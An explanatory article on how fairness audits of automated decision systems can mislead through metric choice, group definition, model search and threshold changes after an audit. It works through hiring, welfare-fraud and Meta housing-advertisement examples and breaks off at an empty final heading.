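# Metric gaming and post-audit threshold changes in fairness audits

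## What a fairness audit measures and how a pass can mislead

A fairness audit tests whether an automated decision system treats groups of people differently, such as men and women or different ethnic groups. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, advertising platforms to decide who sees an advertisement, and police forces to match faces against stored images. Birhane and colleagues defined an audit in 2024 as an independent assessment of a particular target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) adopts their definition. The auditor usually computes a few rates for each group and compares them.

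A system can pass such a test and still produce the disparity the auditor was looking for. The explanation starts with the step between a score and a decision.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a company buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The company picks a threshold, say 60, and invites everyone at or above it to an interview. If it picks 70 instead, an applicant with a 65 is rejected, even though the software, her application and her score are the same. Changing the threshold can therefore affect applicants as much as replacing the software would.

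The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the decision in question. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Researchers often subtract the rates instead and call the difference, here ten percentage points, the demographic parity gap.

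The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how employers must audit automated hiring tools. For tools that produce only scores, not decisions, it substitutes a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the notice's example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 44.7/54.3 = 0.82.

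Whether an impact ratio of 0.8 is good enough is a matter of convention. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the text that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) applies, federal agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a ratio above four-fifths that way. This wording does not cover a ratio of exactly 0.8, as in the example, where the ratio would fall to 0.78 if one fewer woman were selected. A smaller difference between groups can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests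 on small numbers, or if a special recruiting programme has made the pool of applicants unusual.

The proviso about small numbers matters. Even if men and women had the same chance of an interview, a gap of ten percentage points or more would turn up by luck about 15% of the time between two groups of 100, but almost never between two groups of 1,000.

The rule also has less legal force than its fame suggests. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb", and New York's law requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no pass mark. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The guidelines are still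 in effect, but the EEOC intends to rescind them. According to the law firm Ogletree, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, though such dates are aspirational. Even after rescission, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act would still provide for disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring them.

### Measures that depend on who was right for the job

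Selection rates do not account for whether applicants were qualified. A second family of measures does, so it requires the auditor to know, or assume, who was qualified. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani give the standard definitions in *Bias and Fairness*. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of qualified people whom the system selects. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified.

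Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women in the example are qualified. Of those who advance, 40 of the 50 men and 35 of the 40 women are qualified.

| Measure | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 0.80 | 35/50 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| Precision | 40/50 = 0.80 | 35/40 = 0.875 |

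All the figures in the table are correct and describe the same 200 decisions. Among both qualified and unqualified applicants, women are less likely than men to get an interview. But precision is higher for women, because the women who get interviews are more often qualified than the men who do. A vendor who reported only precision could therefore present the tool as slightly better for women than for men.

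Which row matters most depends on what the decision does to people. A false positive in hiring takes up an hour of the employer's time and does not harm the applicant. In face matching, it can lead officers to stop the wrong person. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that auditors focus on false positives when the decision is punitive, and on false negatives (qualified or needy people whom the system passes over) when it is meant to help.

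An employer seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, just as a court that detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released. Selection rates can be calculated from the decisions alone, which is probably one reason regulators rely on them.

### Who does what, and in what order

An audit usually involves four parties. The vendor builds and sells the system. The operator is the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people. The auditor measures the system and writes the report. The regulator, where there is one, makes the rules and may act on the result. A company that uses a system it built itself is both vendor and operator.

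In an example from New York's rules, an employer that wants software to screen résumés asks the vendor for an audit. The vendor gives historical data from several employers to an independent auditor, who calculates the selection rates and impact ratios. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the vendor or the employer. These requirements are a real safeguard, but they don't apply to the data, which the vendor supplies. If the employer has never used the tool before, all of the data may come from other companies. The auditor also doesn't have to know what threshold the employer will set.

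Audits elsewhere follow much the same sequence. Someone chooses the measure, the groups and the data, the auditor calculates the result, and the report comes out. The operator then runs the system on real people, in New York for up to a year before the next audit is due. The choice of measure, groups and data can make the reported result misleading from the start, and the result can also stop matching how the system behaves once it is live.

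### Metric gaming

Metric gaming is choosing or defining the measure, data or groups so that a real disparity does not appear in the reported result, which can be done without falsifying any numbers. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two forms of it by analogy with p-hacking, the practice of trying one statistical analysis after another until something looks significant. In intra-metric hacking, the analyst keeps one measure and adds or drops the attributes it is applied to, while in inter-metric hacking, the analyst keeps the groups and looks for a measure that gives the desired result. "Fairness hacking" is a broader term than metric gaming because it also covers searching for a measure that makes a fair system look biased. Gerchick and colleagues mention a related practice, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select data or models that give more favorable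 results.

Meding and Hagendorff simulated a hypothetical algorithm that was far more accurate for one group than for the other, then ran a range of fairness measures on its output. Several showed a significant bias, but three did not, including statistical parity, which compares selection rates. An auditor who looked only at impact ratios could therefore have passed the algorithm despite the gap in accuracy.

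The choice of groups can matter as much. In New York's résumé case, which uses invented figures, the tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, an impact ratio of 0.979. A report that compared only the sexes would have shown near parity. But when the same applicants are grouped by both sex and ethnicity, the ratio for Native American or Alaska Native women compared with white men is 0.789. That figure is based on only 7 selections among 17 women, and an eighth would have raised it to about 0.90. Finer groups can reveal a disparity that broad ones average away, but they can also produce one that is mostly noise, so an auditor who leaves out a tiny group is not necessarily hiding anything.

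### Post-audit threshold shift

A post-audit threshold shift is a threshold change, made after an audit, that makes the audited result untrue of the live system. In the hiring example, the impact ratio for women was 0.8 at a threshold of 60. Suppose 30 of the 100 men and 18 of the 100 women score 70 or more. If the company raises the threshold to 70 the week after the report comes out, the ratio falls to 0.18/0.30 = 0.6, and the report is correct only for the old threshold.

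Yan and Zhang (2022) point out in *Active Fairness Auditing* that after an audit, "nothing stops the company from changing its model". They consider a company that switches to a different model that still gives the same answers to every question the auditor asked. Changing a threshold is simpler because the model stays the same. This also happens in public services. In British police facial recognition, for example, a threshold setting was reversed after a fairness test.

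A provider may also deceive the auditor during the audit itself, by altering its answers to the auditor's questions while ordinary users get the real ones. The audit then doesn't test the system that people use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reports simulations of a provider that tries to hide half of its unfairness. With the same number of test cases, an audit designed to resist such manipulation was often about twice as likely as a conventional audit to detect it.

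### One ratio, several explanations

An investigator may find that the company's audit report gives a ratio of 0.8, while the past month's interview records give 0.6. At least four explanations could account for the difference.

The company may have deceived the auditor by requesting an audit at a threshold of 60, where the figures looked better, when it had already decided to go live at 70. Alternatively, the audit may have used 60 for convenience, because it was the default in the vendor's software, the vendor had data for it, and nobody asked which setting the company meant to use. The change may also have been an honest response to having twice as many applicants as the company expected. Its managers could not interview them all, so they may have raised the threshold to reduce the number without thinking about the audit.

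In the fourth story, the applicant pool changes while the threshold stays the same. A recruiting drive brings in 50 more women, most of them with less experience, and only 5 of them score 60 or above. The company now selects 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and still selects 50% of men, so the ratio is again 0.6. Rodolfa and colleagues warn that fairness measures hold only for the sample and labels at hand, and here the sample has changed. The federal guidelines allow for a similar case in their proviso about special recruiting.

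The ratio is 0.6 in all four stories, so the investigator cannot tell from the ratio alone which is true. The selection rates behind it help. The men's rate is 30% with the threshold at 70, but stays at 50% in the drift story. A dated record of the live settings would confirm whether the threshold had moved. To tell a later operational change from an audit at the wrong setting, the investigator needs to know when and why the company decided on 70, and application volumes and meeting minutes would help. Telling deception from convenience is harder because it depends on what people knew, especially whether anyone had seen the figures at 70 before choosing 60. Evidence of that is usually in emails and draft reports, which an outside auditor has no power to demand. An operational change can also become deception if a manager raises the threshold to save time, later learns what it did to the ratio,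 and keeps quiet about it.

The women who applied faced a ratio of 0.6 whichever of these accounts is true. The Office of Legal Counsel and the older federal guidelines disagree about how much motive should matter in law, but the motive they address is intent to discriminate. A company can mislead an auditor without wanting to disadvantage women, simply to release a product on time.

Public cases rarely establish motive. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for assessing the risk posed by criminal defendants, was biased against black people because black defendants who did not re-offend were more likely than white ones to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered that black and white defendants with the same score re-offended at about the same rate. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, while Northpointe was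 comparing something close to precision. Because the overall rate of re-offending in the data was higher for black defendants, the tool could not have satisfied both standards at once. Meding and Hagendorff call this arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but concede that nobody can assert that either side did it intentionally. The evidence supports that concession, which fits poorly with the term "fairness hacking" because the term suggests intent.

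The absence of a published audit does not show that an employer has broken New York's audit law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether their software falls under it. Wright and colleagues, whose work Gerchick and colleagues discuss, call this "null compliance".

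## Choosing the metric before the results are known

Suppose a city uses software to choose which welfare claimants its investigators check for fraud. Groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each. In A, 100 people are committing fraud, and in B, 50 are. The software flags 100 people in each group, including 70 of those committing fraud in A and 40 in B.

The figures are hypothetical, but real authorities run such systems. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam tested its system and revised it when the tests showed bias. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and that the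 city then scrapped the system.

An auditor of the hypothetical city could report any of these figures:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate (share of everyone flagged) | 100/1,000 = 10% | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| True positive rate (share of frauds flagged) | 70/100 = 70% | 40/50 = 80% |
| False positive rate (share of innocent people flagged) | 30/900 = 3.3% | 60/950 = 6.3% |
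| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 70/100 = 70% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are right) | 940/1,000 = 94% | 930/1,000 = 93% |

The flag rate is the selection rate for an unfavorable decision. It is the same in both groups here, so the impact ratio is exactly 1. Accuracy is also almost equal, because most people are innocent and the software doesn't flag most of them. But the software flags innocent people in B about 1.9 times as often as innocent people in A, and 60% of its flags in B are wrong, compared with 30% in A.

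The difference in false positive rates is unlikely to be due to chance, since a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 2.9. But the difference in true positive rates, between 70% and 80%, could easily be due to chance because B has only 50 frauds.

### Why the metrics conflict

Equal flag rates cause much of this gap by themselves. B contains only 50 frauds, so software that flags 100 people there must flag at least 50 innocent ones, even if it catches every fraud. In A, it could flag 100 people without flagging anyone innocent.

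Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. If p is a group's base rate, here the share of its members who are committing fraud, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

For A, the false positive rate is 0.10/0.90 × 0.30/0.70 × 0.70 = 3.3%, and for B it is 0.05/0.95 × 0.60/0.40 × 0.80 = 6.3%. The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any system. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

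Suppose the city could redesign the software for group B however it liked. The table shows the results of matching B to A on different measures, rounded to the nearest whole person.

| Version | Flagged | Frauds caught | Innocent people flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, for comparison | 100 | 70 | 30 | 3.3% | 70% |
| B with A's flag rate (the original) | 100 | 40 | 60 | 6.3% | 40% |
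| B with A's precision and true positive rate | 50 | 35 | 15 | 1.6% | 70% |
| B with A's false and true positive rates | 67 | 35 | 32 | 3.4% | 52% |

Matching precision reverses the disparity, so innocent people in A are now about twice as likely to be flagged as those in B. Matching the error rates removes that disparity, but nearly half of B's flags are still wrong, and the flag rates now differ, at 10% and 6.7%.

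Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that serve as probabilities. They set three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 turn out to be frauds. The average score of frauds should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of innocent people.

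The conflict between these conditions follows from simple algebra. Suppose a group has base rate p, its frauds have an average score of x, and its innocent people have an average score of y. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p. Unless x is 1, this rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The other two conditions make x and y the same for both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

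The dispute over COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, had this structure. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of black defendants re-offended, against 39% of white defendants. Chouldechova confirmed both sides' findings. Precision was about equal at cut-offs of 4 or higher on the tool's ten-point scale, but the error rates were unequal. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but a significant imbalance in error rates remained at 7.

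### A reason or an excuse

An operator that has reported only one metric can therefore reasonably reply that no system can pass every test, so it had to choose. The city might have chosen equal flag rates because an investigation is unpleasant even for people it clears, and officials did not want one community to bear more of them. Or it might have chosen precision because it pays for every investigation. The right choice also depends on the use. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting re-offending. A New York employer that reports impact ratios is doing what the law requires.

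I think that reply has some merit, because the theorems rule out closing every gap at once. But they don't show that the operator left the right gap open, or that it had to be so large.

Imagining the results reversed helps to test whether a city's reason for choosing a metric is sincere. Suppose the city justifies using flag rates by saying that equal rates mean equal scrutiny. The next year, its software flags 12% of A and 8% of B, but the false positive rates match. If the city now reports false positive rates instead, equal scrutiny was an excuse. An auditor with only one year's results cannot make this comparison, so it matters a great deal when the city wrote down its reason. A city with a sincere reason should also be willing to publish the disparity its metric doesn't show, which here means reporting the false positive rates of 6.3% and 3.3% next to the equal flag rates.

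In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) doubts that any choice of metric can settle whether a system is fair. He regards fairness metrics as diagnostics at best, never as constraints for a system to satisfy. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, and observes that vendors of hiring software won good publicity from bias audits while avoiding independent tests of whether their products work. The fraud example supports his view. If the city flagged 10% of each group by lottery, the groups would have equal flag rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, but the city would catch only about 15 of the 150 frauds. An auditor should therefore report how well a system works alongside any comparison between groups.

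### Two kinds of fairness hacking

The two kinds of fairness hacking that Meding and Hagendorff describe need different defences. They illustrated intra-metric hacking, which varies the attributes, by simulating 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm with no built-in bias. By chance, the algorithm looked biased on some attributes and perfectly even on others, so an accuser and a defender could each find an attribute that supported their case.

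The standard statistical remedy for this is to demand stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Meding and Hagendorff applied it to a model that predicts how much medical care people will use, based on a US health survey with 134 yes-or-no attributes. The true positive rates of the two racial groups differed by 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After they corrected for 134 comparisons, the interval included zero.

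The correction guards against false accusations, but an operator could abuse it by adding 133 attributes that nobody had asked about, making a significant racial gap insignificant. The auditor therefore needs to fix both the metric and the list of groups in advance.

The same survey also left room for inter-metric hacking, which varies the metric, because 4 of 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and 8 indicated bias against black people. Counting the metrics on each side doesn't settle the question, since some fairness metrics overlap. For example, a false positive rate and a true negative rate always add up to one. Statistical corrections don't help here either, because the metrics measure different things and can disagree however much data the auditor collects. It does help to argue for one metric before anyone knows its result.

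### One model, 28 ways to score it

Even with a fixed metric, analysts have plenty of room to influence the result. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern measured how much in *One Model Many Scores* (2024), using a method from psychology called multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the plausible choices an analyst could make, runs the analysis under every combination, and looks at the spread of results.

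Simson and colleagues used census data to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, such as the type of model and the handling of age and income, which produced 61,440 models. They used the same metric throughout, the largest gap between racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. A score of 0 means no gap, and 1 is the worst possible.

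They then scored every model in 28 ways without changing its predictions, which produced 1,720,320 scores. The 28 ways combined two options for grouping race (comparing each racial group separately or merging all minorities), two for certain small groups (keeping or dropping them), and seven for the test data (using all of it or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles alone). For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the scores covered the entire range from 0 to 1.

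One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the full data with every group separate, and about 0 under the most favorable choices. Much of the difference came from how the groups were defined. The model's score was at most 0.48 with all minorities merged and at least 0.33 with separate groups.

But noise probably accounts for part of the spread. The metric takes the largest gap between any two of nine groups, and the smallest group makes up about 0.01% of the data, so a handful of people can push the score to 1. Also, few auditors would defend some of the 28 options, such as judging a system meant for everyone by its results in San Francisco alone. A spread of 0.9 therefore overstates how much freedom an honest analyst has, although a dishonest analyst needs only one option that looks defensible.

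A regulator or a union could also use the method to expose metric gaming by asking for all 28 results, since scoring one finished model in 28 ways takes little computing. Simson and colleagues warn against using the analysis to search for the best score, and recommend publishing the complete results. They studied a single case, so the choices that matter most may well differ in other cases.

### Searching for a model that passes

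An operator can also keep the evaluation fixed and vary the model. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research showing that fairness metrics vary substantially when developers just retrain the same kind of model, because training involves randomness. A company that trains enough models will eventually find one that looks fair on its test data.

Suppose a company has 20 models that all select 50% of men and 40% of women, and it tests each on a different sample of 500 men and 500 women. Chance will scatter the measured gaps around 10 percentage points with a standard deviation of about 3, so the smallest of the 20 will be about 4 on average. If the company reports the model with that gap, it is reporting a result of chance, and the gap will probably return to about 10 on new data.

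Black, Gillis and Hall call this discrimination-hacking in *D-Hacking* (2024) and stress that it can happen by accident. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap in positive decisions between men and women, using ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression had the largest average gap, 20.08%, compared with 9% to 11% for the others. But on one split its gap was 6.74%, the smallest of the four. Its accuracy on that split was 92.56%, close to its average, so its performance would not have made a reader suspicious.

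On a German credit dataset, logistic regression again had the largest average gap, at 9.22%, and one division brought it down to 0.80%. The four models' averages were within about a point of each other, so calling logistic regression the least fair means little, but the 0.80% is still badly misleading. Gaps also changed with location. A logistic regression model's gap rose from 8.69% in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, to 30.63% when applied to a more rural area nearby.

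Companies should still search for less discriminatory models. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a plaintiff in a US disparate-impact case can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the business equally well. Such alternatives are often available. In the experiments in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), models trained for the same task usually differed by less than 5% in accuracy but by much more in disparate impact. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that developers should deliberately look for the fairer models.

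Judging a rule on data that helped to choose it can make a useless rule look accurate and fair. Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example with two sets of applicants. A rule that selects exactly the qualified people in the first set and everyone in the second has perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second. No score on data already seen can rule out such a rule, but the company can search as widely as it likes if someone tests the result on fresh data.

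### When the right answers are biased

Every measure except the flag rate relies on a record of who really committed fraud or deserved the job, and that record often comes from earlier human decisions. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when those decisions were discriminatory.

They used an audit study, which here means a field experiment with fictitious applicants. Its researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, varying the applicant's age while keeping skills and experience comparable. Applicants of about 50 received 18% fewer callbacks than applicants of about 30, and those of about 65 received 35% fewer. Because the researchers controlled the résumés, they could attribute the difference to age.

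Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate these employers, then tried a common fix. They randomly deleted older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. To check the result, they subtracted the false positive rate for older applicants from the rate for younger ones, so a positive gap means the model favours younger applicants. With a random forest, a standard type of model, the gap was 0.038 before the fix and −0.031 after. The fix seemed to have removed the bias against older applicants and slightly overcorrected.

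They then repaired the test data. They estimated how much being young had raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They changed the outcomes that age seemed to have influenced most, taking callbacks from younger applicants and giving them to older ones until the rates matched. Measured against the repaired outcomes, the gap after the same fix was 0.042, and 0.095 for a neural network. The fix had equalised the training data without removing the employers' preference for younger applicants.

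Nobody knows which applicants lost a callback because of their age, so the repair is an estimate, and the study covers only one dataset and one kind of discrimination. The models also predicted poorly, scoring below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the size of the gap may not carry over to better systems. The direction of the error is more convincing, because the experiment's design gives an independent reason to expect equal callback rates.

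The same problem could affect the fraud example. If investigators have checked group A more closely for years, they will have found more of its fraud, and the difference between 100 frauds and 50 may partly result from those closer checks. The city would then be defending its metric with a difference in base rates that its own investigators had helped create.

### Fixing the choice in advance

A sound procedure starts by identifying the harm and who bears it. Suppose the city freezes a flagged claimant's payments for 30 days during an investigation. This wrongs innocent claimants, who lose a month's money. In Chouldechova's analysis, an innocent person's expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the false positive rate, so the city should compare false positive rates. The expected penalty is 1.0 day in A (30 × 3.3%) and 1.9 days in B (30 × 6.3%). If a flag led to an offer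 of help, the city should compare true positive rates instead.

The next step is to write down the metric, the groups and the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes a protocol for this that puts the burden of proof on the firm. A system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval lies partly within the tolerance and partly outside it, the result is insufficient information, which is not a pass.

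One tolerance they use allows ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. Applying it to the fraud example, and treating the 2,000 claimants as a sample from a larger population, gives the following:

| Metric | Ratio of B to A | 90% interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate | 1.00 | 0.802 to 1.247 | Pass |
| True positive rate | 1.14 | 0.98 to 1.34 | Insufficient information |
| False positive rate | 1.89 | 1.32 to 2.72 | Fail |
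| Precision | 0.57 | 0.45 to 0.72 | Fail |

An operator that could choose its metric after seeing this table could choose its verdict. The width of the interval also affects the verdict. A 95% interval for the false positive rate starts at 1.23, just inside the tolerance, and would change the verdict from failure to insufficient information. Huang and Hooker therefore want the statistical method fixed in advance as well. When they examined premiums from 34 Illinois car insurers for signs that a rating factor was acting as a proxy for race, the usual formula flagged none of the insurers and their corrected formula flagged 16.

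A written plan proves little if the operator can quietly replace it, so someone else should hold a dated copy. *Qistas* (2026), a fairness test for language models, registered its plan publicly on 29 October 2026, including a list of what it would not test. In its first field trial, a human reviewer still caught faulty test items that an automated check had missed. Auditors will sometimes have to correct a plan, and they should date and explain each change.

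The report should then give the results for the metrics the auditor rejected, with the reason for rejecting each. Meding and Hagendorff have some doubts about this, since contradictory figures can confuse readers and not every metric suits every case. Critics may also pick the worst number from the list. Publishing the list still seems worthwhile, because without it outsiders can't tell whether the auditor chose a metric for good reasons or because it was convenient. Black and colleagues suggest that companies also record the analyses they ran before settling on a model, which would show how long they had searched.

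The auditor also needs data that the operator has neither seen nor selected. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how a company can hide an unfair model by handing over carefully chosen records. Black and colleagues propose that regulators test models on a confidential set of cases and refresh the set regularly, because developers can gradually fit their models even to hidden data.

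In the fraud example, the auditor could draw new claims at random after the city has fixed its model. Investigators would have to check some of the people the software did not flag. If they checked only flagged people, they would not find the 30 frauds in A and the 10 in B that the software missed. The false positive rates would barely change, at about 3.2% and 6.3%, but the true positive rate would appear to be 100% in both groups.

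## Checking that the metric counts the harm: Meta's housing advertisements

An auditor can commit to a metric before seeing any results and still measure something other than the harm. This can happen even when a government, a court and an outside reviewer are all involved, as they were in the 2022 settlement between the US Department of Justice and Meta.

The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, over who saw housing advertisements on Facebook. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a broad audience, and Meta's software then decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied partly on users' sex and race, so the people who saw a housing advertisement differed from the audience the advertiser had chosen. Meta denied any wrongdoing. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement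 Agreement* (2022), the company paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system that would make the two audiences more similar.

### What the system measures

The settlement compares the eligible audience for a housing advertisement with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen an advertisement of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who sees the housing advertisement.

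The comparison counts impressions, or individual displays of an advertisement. Suppose the eligible audience is 100 women who each saw 300 advertisements in the past 30 days and 100 men who each saw 200. Women account for 60% of those impressions, so the baseline is 60% women, even though women are half the audience.

"Variance" here does not have its usual statistical meaning. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the formula, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the baseline and its share of the housing advertisement's impressions. If women receive 45% of the impressions and men 55%, then

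variance = ½ × (|0.60 − 0.45| + |0.40 − 0.55|) = 0.15, or 15%

Matching the baseline would require moving 15% of the impressions from men to women. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race or ethnicity from their surnames and where they live.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Variance Reduction System tries to lower this figure while an advertisement is running. Whenever a user could see an advertisement, Meta runs an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. An advertisement's value in the auction is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. Meta usually sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. The system raises the bid to win more auctions for users in the underserved group, or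 lowers it to win fewer for users in the overserved group. Advertisers never see these adjustments. The system doesn't receive any individual's sex or race, but has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the variance.

### The targets and the reviewer

The parties set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements with a variance at or below a given limit. A letter to the court from the Justice Department (2023) lists targets that rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed in force for the rest of the agreement, which was due to end on 27 June 2026. The table shows the first-stage and last-stage targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, and the coverage that Guidehouse verified for May to August 2024.

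| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Verified, May–August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met a slightly lower set of targets for all advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Advertisements with fewer impressions did not count towards either set.

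A 10% limit allows a large relative shortfall when a group is small. Suppose black users make up 15% of the baseline and receive 5% of an advertisement's impressions. The variance is exactly 10%, so the advertisement passes, even though black users received only a third of their baseline share. The targets also require a certain level of variance rather than an improvement, so an advertisement that would have been balanced without the system counts as a success.

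Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, with the Department's consent. The settlement required a reviewer with expertise in algorithmic fairness whom neither side had previously used in the matter. If Meta and the reviewer disagreed about what information the reviewer needed, the court could decide.

Guidehouse checked Meta's method on synthetic data, with 10 million users and 10,000 advertisements, because individual records for the period were not available. It then recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each real advertisement, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It also recalculated coverage after counting every advertisement with a doubtful sample or inconsistent counts as a failure. Coverage fell most for race at the 10% limit among advertisements with at least 300 impressions, from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target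 of 80.1%.

The reviewer's work was careful, but it depended on Meta's counts. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer ran no test advertisements, so it had limited means of checking them. It also received no information on costs. The totals showed how many impressions each group received, but not how many people saw the advertisement.

### The case for the measure

The measure closely fits the Justice Department's allegation that Meta's own software caused the difference between the eligible and actual audiences, because it separates that difference from the effect of the advertiser's choice of audience. The Department concluded that the system would substantially reduce the difference. The agreement also put Meta's ad delivery under court oversight for the first time.

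In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta engineers Timmaraju, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that many definitions of fairness could apply to personalised systems, and offer theirs as a way to achieve more equitable outcomes. Meta said in *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) that it hoped to encourage discussion and consensus about such questions. Weighting people by the number of advertisements they see is also defensible, since someone who spends hours on Facebook has more chances to see any particular advertisement.

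### How a gap can close without helping anyone

Suppose equal numbers of black and white users are eligible to see a housing advertisement, and the two groups are equally active on Facebook. At first the advertisement reaches 1,400 white users and 700 black users, once each. The table shows four ways to reduce the variance to zero.

| Version | White users reached | Black users reached | Impressions (white / black) | Variance |
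| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1,400 | 700 | 1,400 / 700 | 16.7% |
| Impressions move to black users | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 / 1,050 | 0% |
| Only white users lose access | 700 | 700 | 700 / 700 | 0% |
| Both groups lose access | 600 | 600 | 600 / 600 | 0% |
| The same black users see it twice | 1,400 | 700 | 1,400 / 1,400 | 0% |

The second row is the only one in which more black users see the advertisement. In the third, 700 white users lose access and no black user gains it, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down. In the last row, the same 700 black users see the advertisement again. If 700 other black users had seen it instead, the impression counts would be identical, so the reviewer could not have told the two outcomes apart.

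Levelling down can help the worse-off group. If the advertisement is for a single flat, the 700 black users who see it face less competition if fewer white users see it. Showing the advertisement a second time may also reach someone who scrolled past it the first time. But neither benefit reaches anyone who had not already been shown the advertisement, and the targets do not require either benefit.

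The settlement's wording allows both outcomes. It defines variance in terms of impressions throughout, and its targets set no minimum for the number of people an advertisement must reach. Imana and colleagues give a more extreme example: an advertisement that reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times has zero variance by gender, measured against a baseline split evenly between men and women.

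### What the experiments found

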